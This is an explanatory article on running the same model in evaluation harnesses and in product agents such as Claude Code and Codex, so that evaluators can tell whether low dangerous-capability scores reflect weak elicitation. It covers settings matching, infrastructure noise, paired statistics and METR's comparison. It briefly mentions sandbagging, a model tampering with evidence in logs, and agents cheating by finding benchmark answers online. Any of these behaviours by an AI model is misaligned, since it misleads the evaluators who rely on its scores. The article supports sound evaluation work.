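# Testing AI evaluation harnesses against shipped agents on the same tasks

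## Product agents, evaluation harnesses and why their scores are compared

A language model on its own only produces text. To repair a program or probe a network, it needs software that gives it the task, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and eventually ends the session. Researchers call this software a harness or a scaffold, and use the two words almost interchangeably.

AI developers sell their models together with their own harnesses. Anthropic ships Claude Code and OpenAI ships Codex, both of which work directly on a user's files and command line. Anthropic writes in its glossary that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." A product agent is a model together with the harness its developer ships. People who test models for dangerous abilities often use an evaluation harness instead, which is software they write or adapt to run test tasks and collect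 the scores. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete, takes most of those measurements in two harnesses that it did not tune for any one model family.

"Harness" also has a second meaning, which causes confusion. On SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from the code-hosting site GitHub, it means the program that runs a finished agent against the tasks. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, calls this the opposite direction of wrapping, because the SWE-bench program wraps an agent, while an agent's harness wraps a model. An evaluation harness such as METR's also wraps a model.

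Running the same model on the same tasks in an evaluation harness and a product agent shows whether the model performs as well in the harness as in the product. This matters most when an evaluator reports that a model cannot do something dangerous, because a poor harness can be the only reason the model failed.

### One task through the loop

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude Code, traces a request to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and the request. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to run the project's tests. The model cannot run commands itself, so the harness runs the tests, appends the output (three failures) to the conversation and sends the conversation back. On its second turn, the model asks to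 read auth.ts and the matching test file. On its third, it requests an edit and then another test run, and the tests pass. The fourth reply announces the fix. The loop ends there because it is the first reply without a tool call.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's product. Each new Codex prompt contains all of the previous one, followed by the latest tool call and its output.

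Because the history keeps growing, a long task with many files and verbose commands will fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at one call. Claude Code and Codex both respond with compaction, which replaces older history with a shorter version. This loses some information, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may not survive. A harness can also stop a session from outside by capping the number of turns or the money spent. In the auth.ts example, a cap of two tool-using turns would have ended the session before the edit, and the task would have counted as a failure.

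So a model can fail a task because of faults in the harness. In its guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024) lists harness code that cuts off part of the task description, prompts that give the wrong syntax for a tool, and token limits that end a run too early (tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write). Such faults aren't rare. According to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), tool errors account for more than half of the failed tasks in many agent evaluations, though the model can cause these errors too.

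### From a bare loop to a product

The simplest harnesses contain little beyond the cycle just described. In METR's ReAct, for example, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. Mini-SWE-agent, the smallest system that Barbaste and colleagues examined, is roughly 100 lines of Python. Claude Code is near the complex end of the range. The table compares it with mini-SWE-agent, using the source-code study and Anthropic's documentation.

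| Part of the harness | Mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A command line and nothing else | 43 tools, among them separate ones for reading, editing and searching files |
| Long histories | The conversation grows without limit | Automatic compaction near the limit of the context window |
| Subagents | None | The main agent can start others, each with a fresh conversation, and gets back only their final reply |
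| Control over actions | Limits on cost and number of steps | Permission rules and modes, with optional caps on turns and spending |

Product agents also give the model much longer instructions. METR notes that Claude Code and Codex both prompt the model far more elaborately than METR's own harnesses do, and tell it to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Codex has a dedicated tool for updating the plan, and its standing instructions vary by model, but its loop is nearly as simple as ReAct's.

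The permission system needs the most care in testing because the developers designed it for a person at the keyboard. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before it edits files or runs shell commands. When developers run the same loop from their own program, the default mode sends any action outside the pre-approved list to an approval function, and the harness denies the action if they haven't supplied one. The model then receives a rejection message and tries something else or gives up, so an evaluator who overlooked this setting would underestimate the agent's ability. Anthropic offers a mode for isolated machines that bypasses most of the checks. Matching such settings between the two harnesses is a large part of setting up a fair comparison.

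Barbaste and colleagues doubt that the bigger system is the stronger one. In their judgement, the additional code in production systems goes to safety, error recovery, cost control and extensions, and does little to help finish the task. However, they ran no benchmark, and the scores they rely on are self-reported and come from different models at different dates. The team behind Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of command-line tasks, is openly sceptical of using product agents to measure models. In Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025), the post that introduced the team's own neutral agent, Mike Merrill and Alex Shaw object that some products keep asking for approval, that Claude Code runs only Anthropic's models, and that product agents have to run inside the test environment, where a broken network or a missing package can stop them working properly. These are fair objections to using products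 to compare models, but they matter less when the question is what a paying customer can already get out of one particular model.

### Elicitation and the inability claim

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full capability. It includes the wording of prompts, the tools and harness, the computing time allowed for each task, and fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the skill being tested. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, credits the safety organisation Apollo Research with observing that models that fail without tools or a harness often succeed with them. The elicitation gap is the difference between the capability a model shows in a test and its full capability.

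An inability claim is a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, based on its low test scores. Safety cases, the structured arguments developers use to justify releasing a system, rely heavily on such claims. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability, and that later ones would do so less as models cross dangerous capability thresholds.

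*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the inability argument to cyberattacks. It defines inability strictly, as the system not being capable of the harm "even absent any safeguards". The argument starts from a specific threat, in which a technically minded person with no security training uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Evaluators then choose proxy tasks, here "capture the flag" puzzles in which the solver must break into a system to find a hidden string. They set the threshold at raising the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. If the scores stay under it, the developer concludes that the threat is not yet real. This conclusion depends on a side-claim that the evaluators did not under-elicit the model, without which the low scores have no bearing on the threat.

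Goemans and colleagues distinguish prosaic under-elicitation, where the evaluators did not try hard enough, from sandbagging, where the model underperforms on purpose. Comparing harnesses can expose prosaic under-elicitation but is a poor way to detect sandbagging, since a model that holds back in one harness may well hold back in the other.

A weak harness is unsafe as well as inaccurate because its faults, such as a truncated prompt or a broken tool, normally lower the score, and a low score supports the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Some errors raise the score instead, as when an agent finds the benchmark's answers online. Developers have every reason to find and fix faults that lower their score on a public leaderboard, but in a danger test a low score looks like good news, so nobody is under pressure to look for them. The effect can be large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*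 (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three harnesses on a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. The choice of harness alone changed one model's accuracy by 28 percentage points, or by 14 if runs spoiled by a software defect count as failures.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU AI Code of Practice requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the abilities of likely misusers and the model's expected context of use. For a coding model, that context clearly includes the product agent its developer sells.

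### What each result shows

In a paired run, the same model attempts the same tasks in two harnesses, with settings matched as closely as possible. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks in the evaluator's harness and 55 in the product agent, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. The evaluator's harness has then missed capability that is available to anyone who buys the product. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators who have several versions of a harness should use the highest-scoring one, so here they would use the product agent's score of 55.

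The gap means the evaluator no longer has grounds to trust the low score. It does not show that the model is dangerous, since the model could still fall short of the threshold on the tasks that matter in either harness. The evaluator can improve the harness or run the dangerous tasks in the stronger one. Goemans and colleagues mention a protection that takes less work, which is to set the threshold conservatively enough that a moderate rise in performance would not cross it.

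Suppose both harnesses solve 40 tasks. The evaluator's harness has then reached the minimum set by the product agent, but only on those tasks. This is only a minimum partly because the product is designed for work alongside a person, and its developers may not have drawn out the model's full capability either. Attackers can write a harness for a single purpose. Matching Claude Code is also not evidence that a model meets the much higher standard for an inability claim. In the version of the argument given in *Safety Cases* (2024), the model must fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them, and would have to remain harmless if its developer published it without restrictions.

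Harnesses also change over time. Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eight harnesses in April and July 2026 and had to revise three of their earlier observations substantially. A match with last spring's Codex therefore doesn't establish a match with the current version.

A model can also get the same total in two harnesses while solving different tasks. For example, it might solve the same 30 tasks in both, plus ten more in each that it fails in the other. Counting those 20 discordant tasks, the model has solved 50 tasks overall, though it scores 40 in each harness. Some of the difference will be chance, since a model often solves a task on one attempt and fails it on the next. Distinguishing chance from a real harness effect takes repeated runs and a suitable test.

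If the evaluator's harness outscores the product, the evaluator has to check that the product ran properly before concluding that the harness comfortably exceeds the minimum standard set by the product. The product may have spent its turns waiting for an approval that never came, or the provider's safety filters may have stopped it partway.

### Software tasks as a stand-in

The claim under test may concern cyberattacks or biological weapons, but most paired runs use ordinary software engineering tasks, partly because different groups can run the same public tasks and check one another's figures. Scoring is also automatic. Epoch AI describes a Terminal-Bench task as a folder holding an instruction, a packaged computing environment and a test script that determines whether the agent succeeded. Epoch AI reports those scores for each pairing of model and agent because the agent affects the result.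 Goemans and colleagues advise evaluators to watch the leaderboards of public agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, to see which enhancements others are using. Anthropic and OpenAI have also put their effort into coding, so their agents set the most demanding floor there. A product will attempt a software task, whereas its filters may block an attack.

The comparison then assumes that a harness that does well on software tasks also does well on dangerous-capability tasks. METR's guidelines give some reason to believe this. They distinguish "spurious" failures, such as a truncated prompt, an inaccurate tool description, or an answer submitted unchecked with most of the budget unused. Fixing one of these helps on nearly every kind of task. If a harness's weaknesses are mostly of this kind, software tasks will reveal them, and a harness that does about as well as Claude Code on bug reports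 is probably free of them.

The same guidelines describe "tradeoffs", another group of failures in which a fix helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step will do better where mistakes are serious but run out of tokens on long tasks. A browsing tool may handle most sites but break on the few that a particular task needs. Software tests may not reveal these weaknesses, and tuning makes the problem worse. METR warns about harnesses fitted too closely to the tasks used to develop them. A harness tuned on public coding benchmarks could match the product on those benchmarks and do badly elsewhere. METR also calls its recommendations informed guesses and says it has not confirmed by experiment that the failure types behave as described.

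Findings from software tasks probably apply to some dangerous tasks more than others. Writing an exploit is programming, and it requires the same shell, files and long histories as fixing a bug. Planning a laboratory procedure has much less in common with fixing a bug. Carry-over from software to dangerous tasks is therefore an assumption. The most direct tests of it are comparisons on exploit-writing and penetration testing, where evaluators have run general coding agents on the hazardous work itself.

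## How to set up and analyse a paired run

Two open-source tools handle most of the mechanics of a paired run. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, can run a product agent in place of the evaluator's own harness. Harbor, from the team behind Terminal-Bench, does the same for Terminal-Bench and other benchmarks. Neither gives a fair comparison by default, because settings such as reasoning effort and network access can unintentionally differ between the two runs. The evaluator has to match those settings, then work out whether any remaining gap in scores is bigger than chance would produce.

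### Claude Code and Codex inside Inspect

An Inspect evaluation consists of a set of tasks, a scorer and a "solver", which attempts the tasks. In one example from the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation, the solver is a plain ReAct loop that attempts a capture-the-flag task with a command line and a to-do list. An evaluator can replace that loop with Claude Code or Codex CLI by changing a line or two of code, leaving the tasks, containers and scorer unchanged. The product agents come in *Inspect SWE*, an add-on package from Meridian Labs, which develops Inspect with the institute.

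The UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Bridge* page describes how a product connects to Inspect. The product runs in the task's sandbox, an isolated container that keeps the agent away from the evaluator's own machine. A small relay program runs there too, and the evaluator's code sets the product to send its requests to the relay instead of to Anthropic's or OpenAI's servers. The product assembles its prompt as usual, and the relay passes the request to Inspect, which sends it to the model under test. The reply comes back by the same route. If it contains a tool call, the product runs the command itself, inside the sandbox.

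Since every model call passes through Inspect, the evaluator's token and time limits apply to the product, and Inspect logs each call. The record of tool use is less reliable because Inspect does not run or check the product's own shell commands and file edits, so the log holds only what the product reported about them. If a model might tamper with evidence, the institute advises evaluators who need a reliable record to use one of Inspect's native agents.

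The relay also changes some of what the product sends. By default it discards the product's settings for temperature (how random the model's output is), maximum reply length and reasoning effort, because the product chose them for the model named in its own configuration and Inspect may be serving a different one. It removes almost all request headers, including the one that turns on Anthropic's beta features. It also sends Claude Code's background calls, some of which are meant for a smaller model, to the main model. These defaults make sense for running any model in any agent, but they are less suitable when the aim is to establish a floor, because the product in the sandbox is no longer quite what a customer has. An evaluator who knows about these changes can switch the original behaviour back on.

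When evaluators give Codex their own tools, such as a database search, Inspect's relay may deny every call to them. With most current GPT models, Codex has the model write a script that calls the tools, but the relay by default allows only calls that match a direct request from the model. Until the evaluator turns this check off for those tools, the model will appear unable to use them.

### Running a product with nobody at the keyboard

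Inspect SWE runs both products in their unattended modes, with permission prompts and the products' own sandboxing switched off. Getting this to work took many fixes. The table lists some of them from the package's changelog (Meridian Labs, 2026), with the likely effect of leaving each problem unfixed.

| Date | Change in Inspect SWE | Likely effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September 2025 | Close the input channel when a product starts, which one type of container cluster needed | The product waits for typing that never comes |
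| 23 February 2026 | Supply Claude Code's login settings in advance, to fix a silent failure | The product never reaches the model, and the task counts as failed |
| 18 March 2026 | Retry Claude Code up to three times after a crash | A software fault counts as a lack of ability |
| 13 April 2026 | Raise Codex's limit on a streamed reply from 5 to 60 minutes | Long replies end early |
| 13 April 2026 | Change how Claude Code reopens a session, because the old way sometimes lost history | The model forgets earlier work |
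| 29 April 2026 | Set Codex's approval policy to "never" and give it full access, in the mode where another program drives it | Codex stops to ask permission |

Almost all of these faults lower the product's score. In a paired run, that score is the floor the evaluation harness must reach, so a weak harness can pass if the score is too low. METR made its own changes to the wrappers before relying on them.

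### Harbor and Terminal-Bench

Harbor calls one attempt at one task a trial and a collection of trials a job. A single command starts a job. For its 2.1 leaderboard, Terminal-Bench (2026) gives a command that names the dataset, agent and model and sets five attempts per task. To pair two harnesses, an evaluator runs the command twice, changing only the agent, for instance from Claude Code to Terminus 2, Terminal-Bench's neutral agent.

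The two agents run in different places, however. Harbor's *Agents* page distinguishes installed agents, which run inside the task's container without a user interface, from external agents, which send commands in from outside. Claude Code is an installed agent, while Terminus 2 runs as a separate process and sends keystrokes to a terminal session in the container. An installed agent uses some of the memory set aside for the task, so if the container's limits are tight, Claude Code has less memory to work with than Terminus 2.

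Changing only the agent's name in a Harbor command can also change the model's reasoning effort, because Harbor uses each agent's default unless the command specifies one. R users can run Claude Code and Codex alongside their own harness through a tidyverse package that relies on Inspect SWE and applies the same scorer to all of them.

### The settings to match

There are eight settings to match. The first is the model snapshot, the exact version of the model. Vendors move users to new models without asking. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.2 the default Fable model in Claude Code. From that day, an evaluator who had fixed the earlier version in one harness and used the default in the other would have been comparing two models. Inspect's relay sends requests to the model the evaluator chose, which removes most of this risk, but a product run outside the relay needs the full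 version name.

Reasoning effort controls how much the model reasons before it answers. If the product runs at a higher effort than the evaluation harness, some or all of its lead comes from the extra reasoning. Inspect ignores the product's effort setting and Harbor keeps it, so the same product can run at different efforts in the two tools. It is safest to set the effort explicitly in both commands. If the result is meant as a floor, the effort should be the highest that customers can select, since a determined user would select it.

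Budgets are harder to equalise, because no unit is neutral. Inspect can cap each attempt by messages, tokens, dollars, total running time or working time. A cap on total tokens counts Claude Code's lengthy standing instructions on every request. A cap on messages or tool calls favours whichever harness gets more done per step. Under a cap on running time, how much a harness can do depends on how fast the provider responds. One solution is to set the budget high enough that neither harness is likely to reach it, and report how often either does. Terminal-Bench 4.0 does roughly this by giving every task eight hours. Its team found that frontier models rarely or never ran out of time, though Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. Claude Sonnet 5 also exceeded its limit on reply length, perhaps because the team had not switched on a setting that allows longer replies.

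The software that enforces a limit can also affect the result. Before a fix on 31 October 2026, a product reaching a limit inside Inspect's relay could end the whole attempt instead of only the agent (UK AI Security Institute, *Changelog*, 2026). A run from before the fix is not safe to pair with one from after it if either run hit a limit.

Network access can raise a score without reflecting skill. Web search runs on the provider's servers, so a product with search enabled reaches the internet even when the sandbox has no connection. The relay blocks search unless the evaluator allows it, but most Inspect SWE agents allow it by default. A product could then look up the solution to a public task while the evaluation harness has no search. This is a realistic worry, as public solutions led Terminal-Bench to drop two tasks from version 4.0. An evaluator can switch search off in the product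 or provide it to both the product and the harness.

If the two halves of an experiment run a week apart, they may test different versions of a product. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.259 to v2.1.260 Major Updates*, counted 103 changes across two releases on 2 and 3 September 2026, four of them incompatible with earlier behaviour. The wrapper described in Meridian Labs' *Claude Code* uses any copy it finds in the sandbox, or else downloads the current stable version. The wrapper described in Meridian Labs' *Codex CLI* downloads the latest version. Both wrappers also accept an exact version number, and Meridian Labs once fixed Claude Code at version 2.1.3 for about ten days to avoid a fault in compaction. The Codex wrapper's standing instructions depend on a model profile whose default has changed over time, so the evaluator should specify the profile that belongs to the model under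 test.

Retries give a harness extra chances. The Claude Code wrapper repeats a run up to three times after a crash and up to three times after a refusal, whereas Inspect by default does not repeat a failed attempt for an ordinary agent. Repeating a crashed run is reasonable if both harnesses do it. Retrying after a wrong answer gives the agent another chance to solve the task, so the number of submissions allowed has to match. Inspect's capture-the-flag example allows three per task, and an evaluator who swaps in Claude Code without setting the same number has changed the test. Rules for refusals also have to match, including whether a fallback model may answer.

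Scoring should be the easiest setting to match, since both runs can use the same test script, but they must also use the same version of it. Terminal-Bench now numbers its releases so that the first digit changes when evaluators must run the agents again, the second when they need only regrade the saved work, and the third when old results still stand. An earlier revision, to version 2.1, changed 28 tasks. Terminal-Bench (2026) reported the largest gains on tasks that agents had been failing because of outdated dependencies, mismatched resources or faulty specifications, so a harness tested on the old version would look weaker than a product tested on the new one. The rule for combining repeated attempts has to match too. Inspect can report either the average or the best of five attempts, and the best is nearly always higher.

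### Infrastructure noise

Machine resources are the eighth setting, and the one with a direct measurement. Anthropic began the work reported in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 disagreed with the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container faults, most of them unrelated to the model.

The cause was how Anthropic's cluster enforced memory limits. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of processor power and memory for each task. A container system has two memory settings: the amount it guarantees and the limit at which it kills the container. Anthropic's cluster had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use was enough to end the attempt. The leaderboard ran on a system that enforced the limits less strictly.

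Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell with each looser setting, from 5.8% under strict enforcement to 0.5% with no cap. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under strict enforcement, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01).

Up to three times the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1% but the success rate barely changed (p = 0.40), because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, because the extra memory was now helping the agent solve tasks. For example, one task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some models start by installing the standard Python data-science packages, which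 crashes the container unless it has plenty of memory. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little.

A harness can push a model toward an approach that uses more or fewer resources, through its instructions or by starting several processes at once. The same resource limit may therefore affect the product and the evaluation harness differently. Anthropic did not test this, since it used one harness throughout. The size of the effect of resource limits differed between Anthropic's models, and Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models. On SWE-bench, with 227 problems and ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

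Anthropic recommends setting the guaranteed amount and the ceiling separately, and choosing them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a ceiling of three times the recommended figure kept the difference within noise. Terminal-Bench used the same method to set resources in version 4.0. Anthropic also suspects, from anecdotal evidence only, that pass rates vary with the time of day because traffic slows the provider's servers. Running the two harnesses side by side over several days, instead of one after the other, is an easy way to guard against this.

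Given these results, it is risky to run the evaluation harness in-house and take the product's score from a public leaderboard, though this is a common shortcut. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the setups match.

### A comparison that changes the model as well

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) shows what goes wrong when paired runs use different models. Agents received the code from five recent machine-learning papers, with each paper's new method removed, and were asked to devise a method of their own that would beat the older ones. Each agent's score was its result divided by the published one, so a score of 1 matches the paper.

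Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.240, and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 0.621. Garikaparthi and colleagues report this large gap under the heading of scaffold sensitivity, but it doesn't show which scaffold is better because the model changed along with the harness. They credit Codex with strong debugging and engineering ability, which could come from the model, the harness or the combination. The averages also don't show that Claude Code produced no valid result on three of the five tasks, each of which counted as zero. On one of the two tasks it finished, it scored 0.985 to Codex's 0.979.

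Comparing either product with the researchers' own harness, RG-Agent, has the same problem, because more than the harness differs. RG-Agent ran GPT-5 at "high" effort with limits of $10 and 12 hours. Codex ran GPT-5.2-Codex at "xhigh" effort, and the products' limits were $20 and 24 hours. The budget probably mattered little, because RG-Agent's best runs did not improve when the researchers resumed them with another $10 and 12 hours, but the differences in model and effort remain. Garikaparthi and colleagues write that scaffold comparisons are meaningful only under identical settings, and they took care over search access, prompts and budgets. To isolate the harness, they would have needed to run GPT-5.2-Codex in both RG-Agent and Codex with the same effort setting and budget.

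### Counting the discordant tasks

Suppose an evaluator has matched the settings and run one model on 100 tasks, once in the product and once in the evaluation harness. These invented results group the tasks by their outcome in each run.

| | Harness solved it | Harness failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Product solved it | 46 | 9 |
| Product failed it | 3 | 42 |

The product solved 55 of the 100 tasks and the harness solved 49, a gap of 6 percentage points. The 46 tasks that both solved and the 42 that both failed give no evidence about which is stronger. That evidence comes from the 12 discordant tasks, which only one of them solved. The product solved 9 of these and the harness solved 3.

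The exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two harnesses were equally good. In that case each discordant task would be equally likely to favour either one, like a fair coin toss, so we calculate the chance of 9 or more heads in 12 tosses. Of the 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely sequences, 220 have exactly 9 heads, 66 have 10, 12 have 11 and 1 has 12, which makes 299. The chance is 299 ÷ 4,096, or 0.073. The usual two-sided test also counts equally uneven splits in the harness's favour, which doubles the figure to p = 0.146. The gap is not significant at the conventional 5% level.

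The p-value depends on how many tasks only one of the two systems solved, as well as on the gap between their totals. If the product had solved 6 tasks that the harness failed and the harness had solved none that the product failed, the gap would still be 6 points, but p would be 0.031. With a split of 30 to 24, the gap would again be 6 points, but p would be about 0.5. Evaluators should release the result for each task, because the test cannot be run from the totals alone.

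A paired run on a very small benchmark can't reach significance at the 0.05 level. ResearchGym has five tasks, so even if one harness does better on all five, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

Before running the test, the evaluator has to decide what to do with attempts that broke for outside reasons, such as a container crash. The better rule is to repeat the attempt or, failing that, to drop the task from both sets of results. Counting the crash as a failure can make a task discordant for a reason unrelated to either system. In Starace's study, counting spoiled runs as failures halved one model's gap between harnesses.

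With only 12 discordant tasks, the evaluator can also read the runs for each one. If truncated output or tool errors caused most of the harness's nine losses, the evaluator knows what to fix, whatever the p-value.

### Showing that a harness is good enough

A p-value of 0.146 does not establish that the harness matches the product, because the test may have had too few tasks to detect a difference. On a benchmark of five tasks, every harness would get a non-significant result, so an evaluator could get a reassuring answer just by running a small experiment.

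A confidence interval makes the problem visible. Each task contributes +1 to the gap if only the product solved it, −1 if only the harness did, and 0 otherwise. In the invented example the average is 0.06, and its standard error is

√(0.12 − 0.06²) ÷ √100 = 0.034,

where 0.12 is the share of discordant tasks. The 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 12.7 points. The data are compatible with no difference, and equally with a harness that misses almost 13 points of the model's ability.

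The non-inferiority test requires evidence that the harness is not much worse than the product. The evaluator first sets a margin, the largest tolerable shortfall, say 5 points. The null hypothesis is that the harness is worse than the product by at least that much. To test this at the one-sided 5% level, the evaluator adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed gap to get an upper limit, and the harness passes if this limit is below the margin. In the example, the limit is 6 + 1.645 × 3.4, or about 11.6 points, so the harness fails even though the McNemar test found no significant difference.

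Too few tasks now work against the evaluator, which is the right way round for an inability claim. The drawback is the number of tasks a good harness needs in order to pass. Suppose that the two harnesses are truly equal. The usual approximate formula is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × d ÷ m²

where n is the number of tasks, d is the share of them that will be discordant and m is the margin. The value z₁ comes from the error rate of the test. It is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% level, meaning that a harness exactly 5 points worse would pass one time in twenty. The value z₂ comes from the power, which is the chance that an equal harness passes, and is 0.842 for 80%. With 20% of tasks discordant and a 5-point margin,

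n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.20 ÷ 0.05² = 6.185 × 0.20 ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 495.

If 20% of tasks are discordant, meaning that either the harness or the shipped agent solves them but not both, an evaluator needs about 495 tasks to test for a 5-point margin. Even then, a harness equal to the shipped agent would fail the test one time in five. With 100 tasks and the same assumptions, the smallest margin the test can support is about 11 points. A 10-point margin needs 124 tasks. If only 10% of tasks are discordant, the number needed for a 5-point margin halves to about 250.

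The formula also assumes no true difference between the harness and the product. If the harness is really 2 points worse, still within the margin, the experiment has to distinguish a gap of 2 points from 5 instead of 0 from 5, which raises the requirement to about 1,370 tasks. An evaluator who expects the product to be slightly ahead should plan for the larger sample or improve the harness first.

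Repeated attempts can reduce the number of tasks needed, depending on why the tasks were discordant. A model that solves a task half the time in either harness will get different results in the two harnesses 50% of the time. If it solves the task 90% of the time, the results will differ 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Tasks that every model always solves are never discordant, so they don't help the comparison. Terminal-Bench calls these tasks saturated and has begun to remove them. If all the discordance in the example were due to chance, averaging five attempts per task in each harness would divide the variance by five, and 99 tasks would be enough. If the harnesses instead reliably solve different tasks, repeats barely help and the evaluator needs more tasks. Running the evaluation harness twice and counting the tasks whose results differ gives an estimate of how much discordance is due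 to chance.

When both systems attempt each of 100 tasks five times, the evaluator should average each system's attempts within each task and then compare the averages across tasks. Attempts at the same task resemble one another, so putting all 500 pairs into the McNemar test would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Running more tasks and attempts reduces only chance error. Anthropic measured a 6-point effect from resource limits, which is larger than the 5-point margin here. If a mismatch of that size lowered the product's score, a harness several points worse than the product could pass, and a larger sample would make it more likely to pass.

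## METR's time-horizon tasks in Claude Code and Codex

In a note of 13 February 2026, METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own harnesses on its standard tasks. Nikola Jurkovic, the author according to METR's *Notes*, ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and neither product did clearly better than METR's harnesses. METR's measurements of AI agents are among the most quoted in the field, and most of them come from harnesses it wrote itself. Readers often suspect that these figures are too low, because Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more work into Claude Code and Codex.

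### The 50% time horizon

The figure compared was the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the time a human expert needs for tasks that an agent is expected to complete half the time. Agents usually finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours.

For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Each agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

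p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 162 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. Those two estimates imply a β of about 0.82, so the curve predicts success on about 29% of attempts at an eight-hour task.

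The February comparison used METR's newer suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. On that suite, METR had estimated time horizons of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 (95% confidence interval 170 to 729) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (117 to 480). In March, METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting, which changed its estimates. METR (2026) warned that time horizons are not precise, citing the interval for Opus 4.5 on an older, smaller suite, which ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

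Intervals this wide can hide a real difference between harnesses. If a better harness raised success from 50% to 55% on tasks at the model's horizon, the horizon would grow by about 28%, given a β of 0.82. The interval for Opus 4.5 runs from roughly half the central estimate to more than double it.

### Two models, four harnesses

METR's ReAct is the bare loop of action and result described earlier. At each step in Triframe, an advisor subagent suggests a strategy, several actor subagents propose actions, and several rater subagents compare the proposals. Triframe then carries out only the highest-rated action. METR built Triframe for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, but considers it suited to reasoning models in general.

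| Model | METR's harness | Product | Token budget | Product ahead in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 8 million | 50.7% of bootstrap samples |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 16 million | 14.5% of bootstrap samples |

METR had already measured both models in its own harnesses, so Jurkovic only had to run Claude Code and Codex. He used the Inspect SWE wrappers, adding a message that told the agent how much of its token budget was left and a retry when a request to the model timed out. He left out the token messages for one of the 69 task families in HCAST, which makes up much of the suite, because of a scoring problem.

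Then he looked for tasks where a product had done much worse than METR's harness and read the transcripts. In some cases the scoring code had rejected a correct answer because it contained a space or a line break, so he rescored those attempts. He also had a language model scan every run for cheating and reviewed the flagged runs by hand.

This search for faults concentrated on tasks the products had lost, which is the useful direction when the product sets the floor.

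### What the bootstrap shares mean

A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on which tasks and attempts were used. METR randomly samples its task families, tasks and runs with replacement, so some tasks appear more than once and others drop out. It refits the curve to that sample, records the horizon and repeats this many times. The 50.7% in the table is the share of samples in which Opus 4.5 had a longer horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct.

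A share this close to half favours neither harness. For GPT-5, Codex led in 14.5% of samples and Triframe in the other 85.5%. This favours Triframe, but it isn't significant by the usual two-sided standard, which would require Codex to lead in fewer than 2.5% or more than 97.5% of samples. METR therefore reports no significant difference for either model.

The GPT-5 result is the more reassuring of the two for an evaluator who wants to know whether a harness reaches the floor, because Codex led in only about one sample in seven. Claude Code led in half of the samples, but that share does not show the size of the lead, which a non-inferiority test would need. The share could be 50% whether the two horizons typically differed by 5% or by a factor of two.

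METR had used a more sensitive method a few weeks earlier, when it moved its evaluations from Vivaria, a platform it had built in-house, to Inspect. It ran five models on the same tasks in both systems and compared each model's scores task by task with a paired t-test. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 minutes in Inspect, and GPT-4o's was 9.2 minutes in Vivaria and 6.0 in Inspect. The confidence intervals overlapped heavily, but in the paired test both models scored significantly higher in Vivaria. METR took this as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including its prompts.

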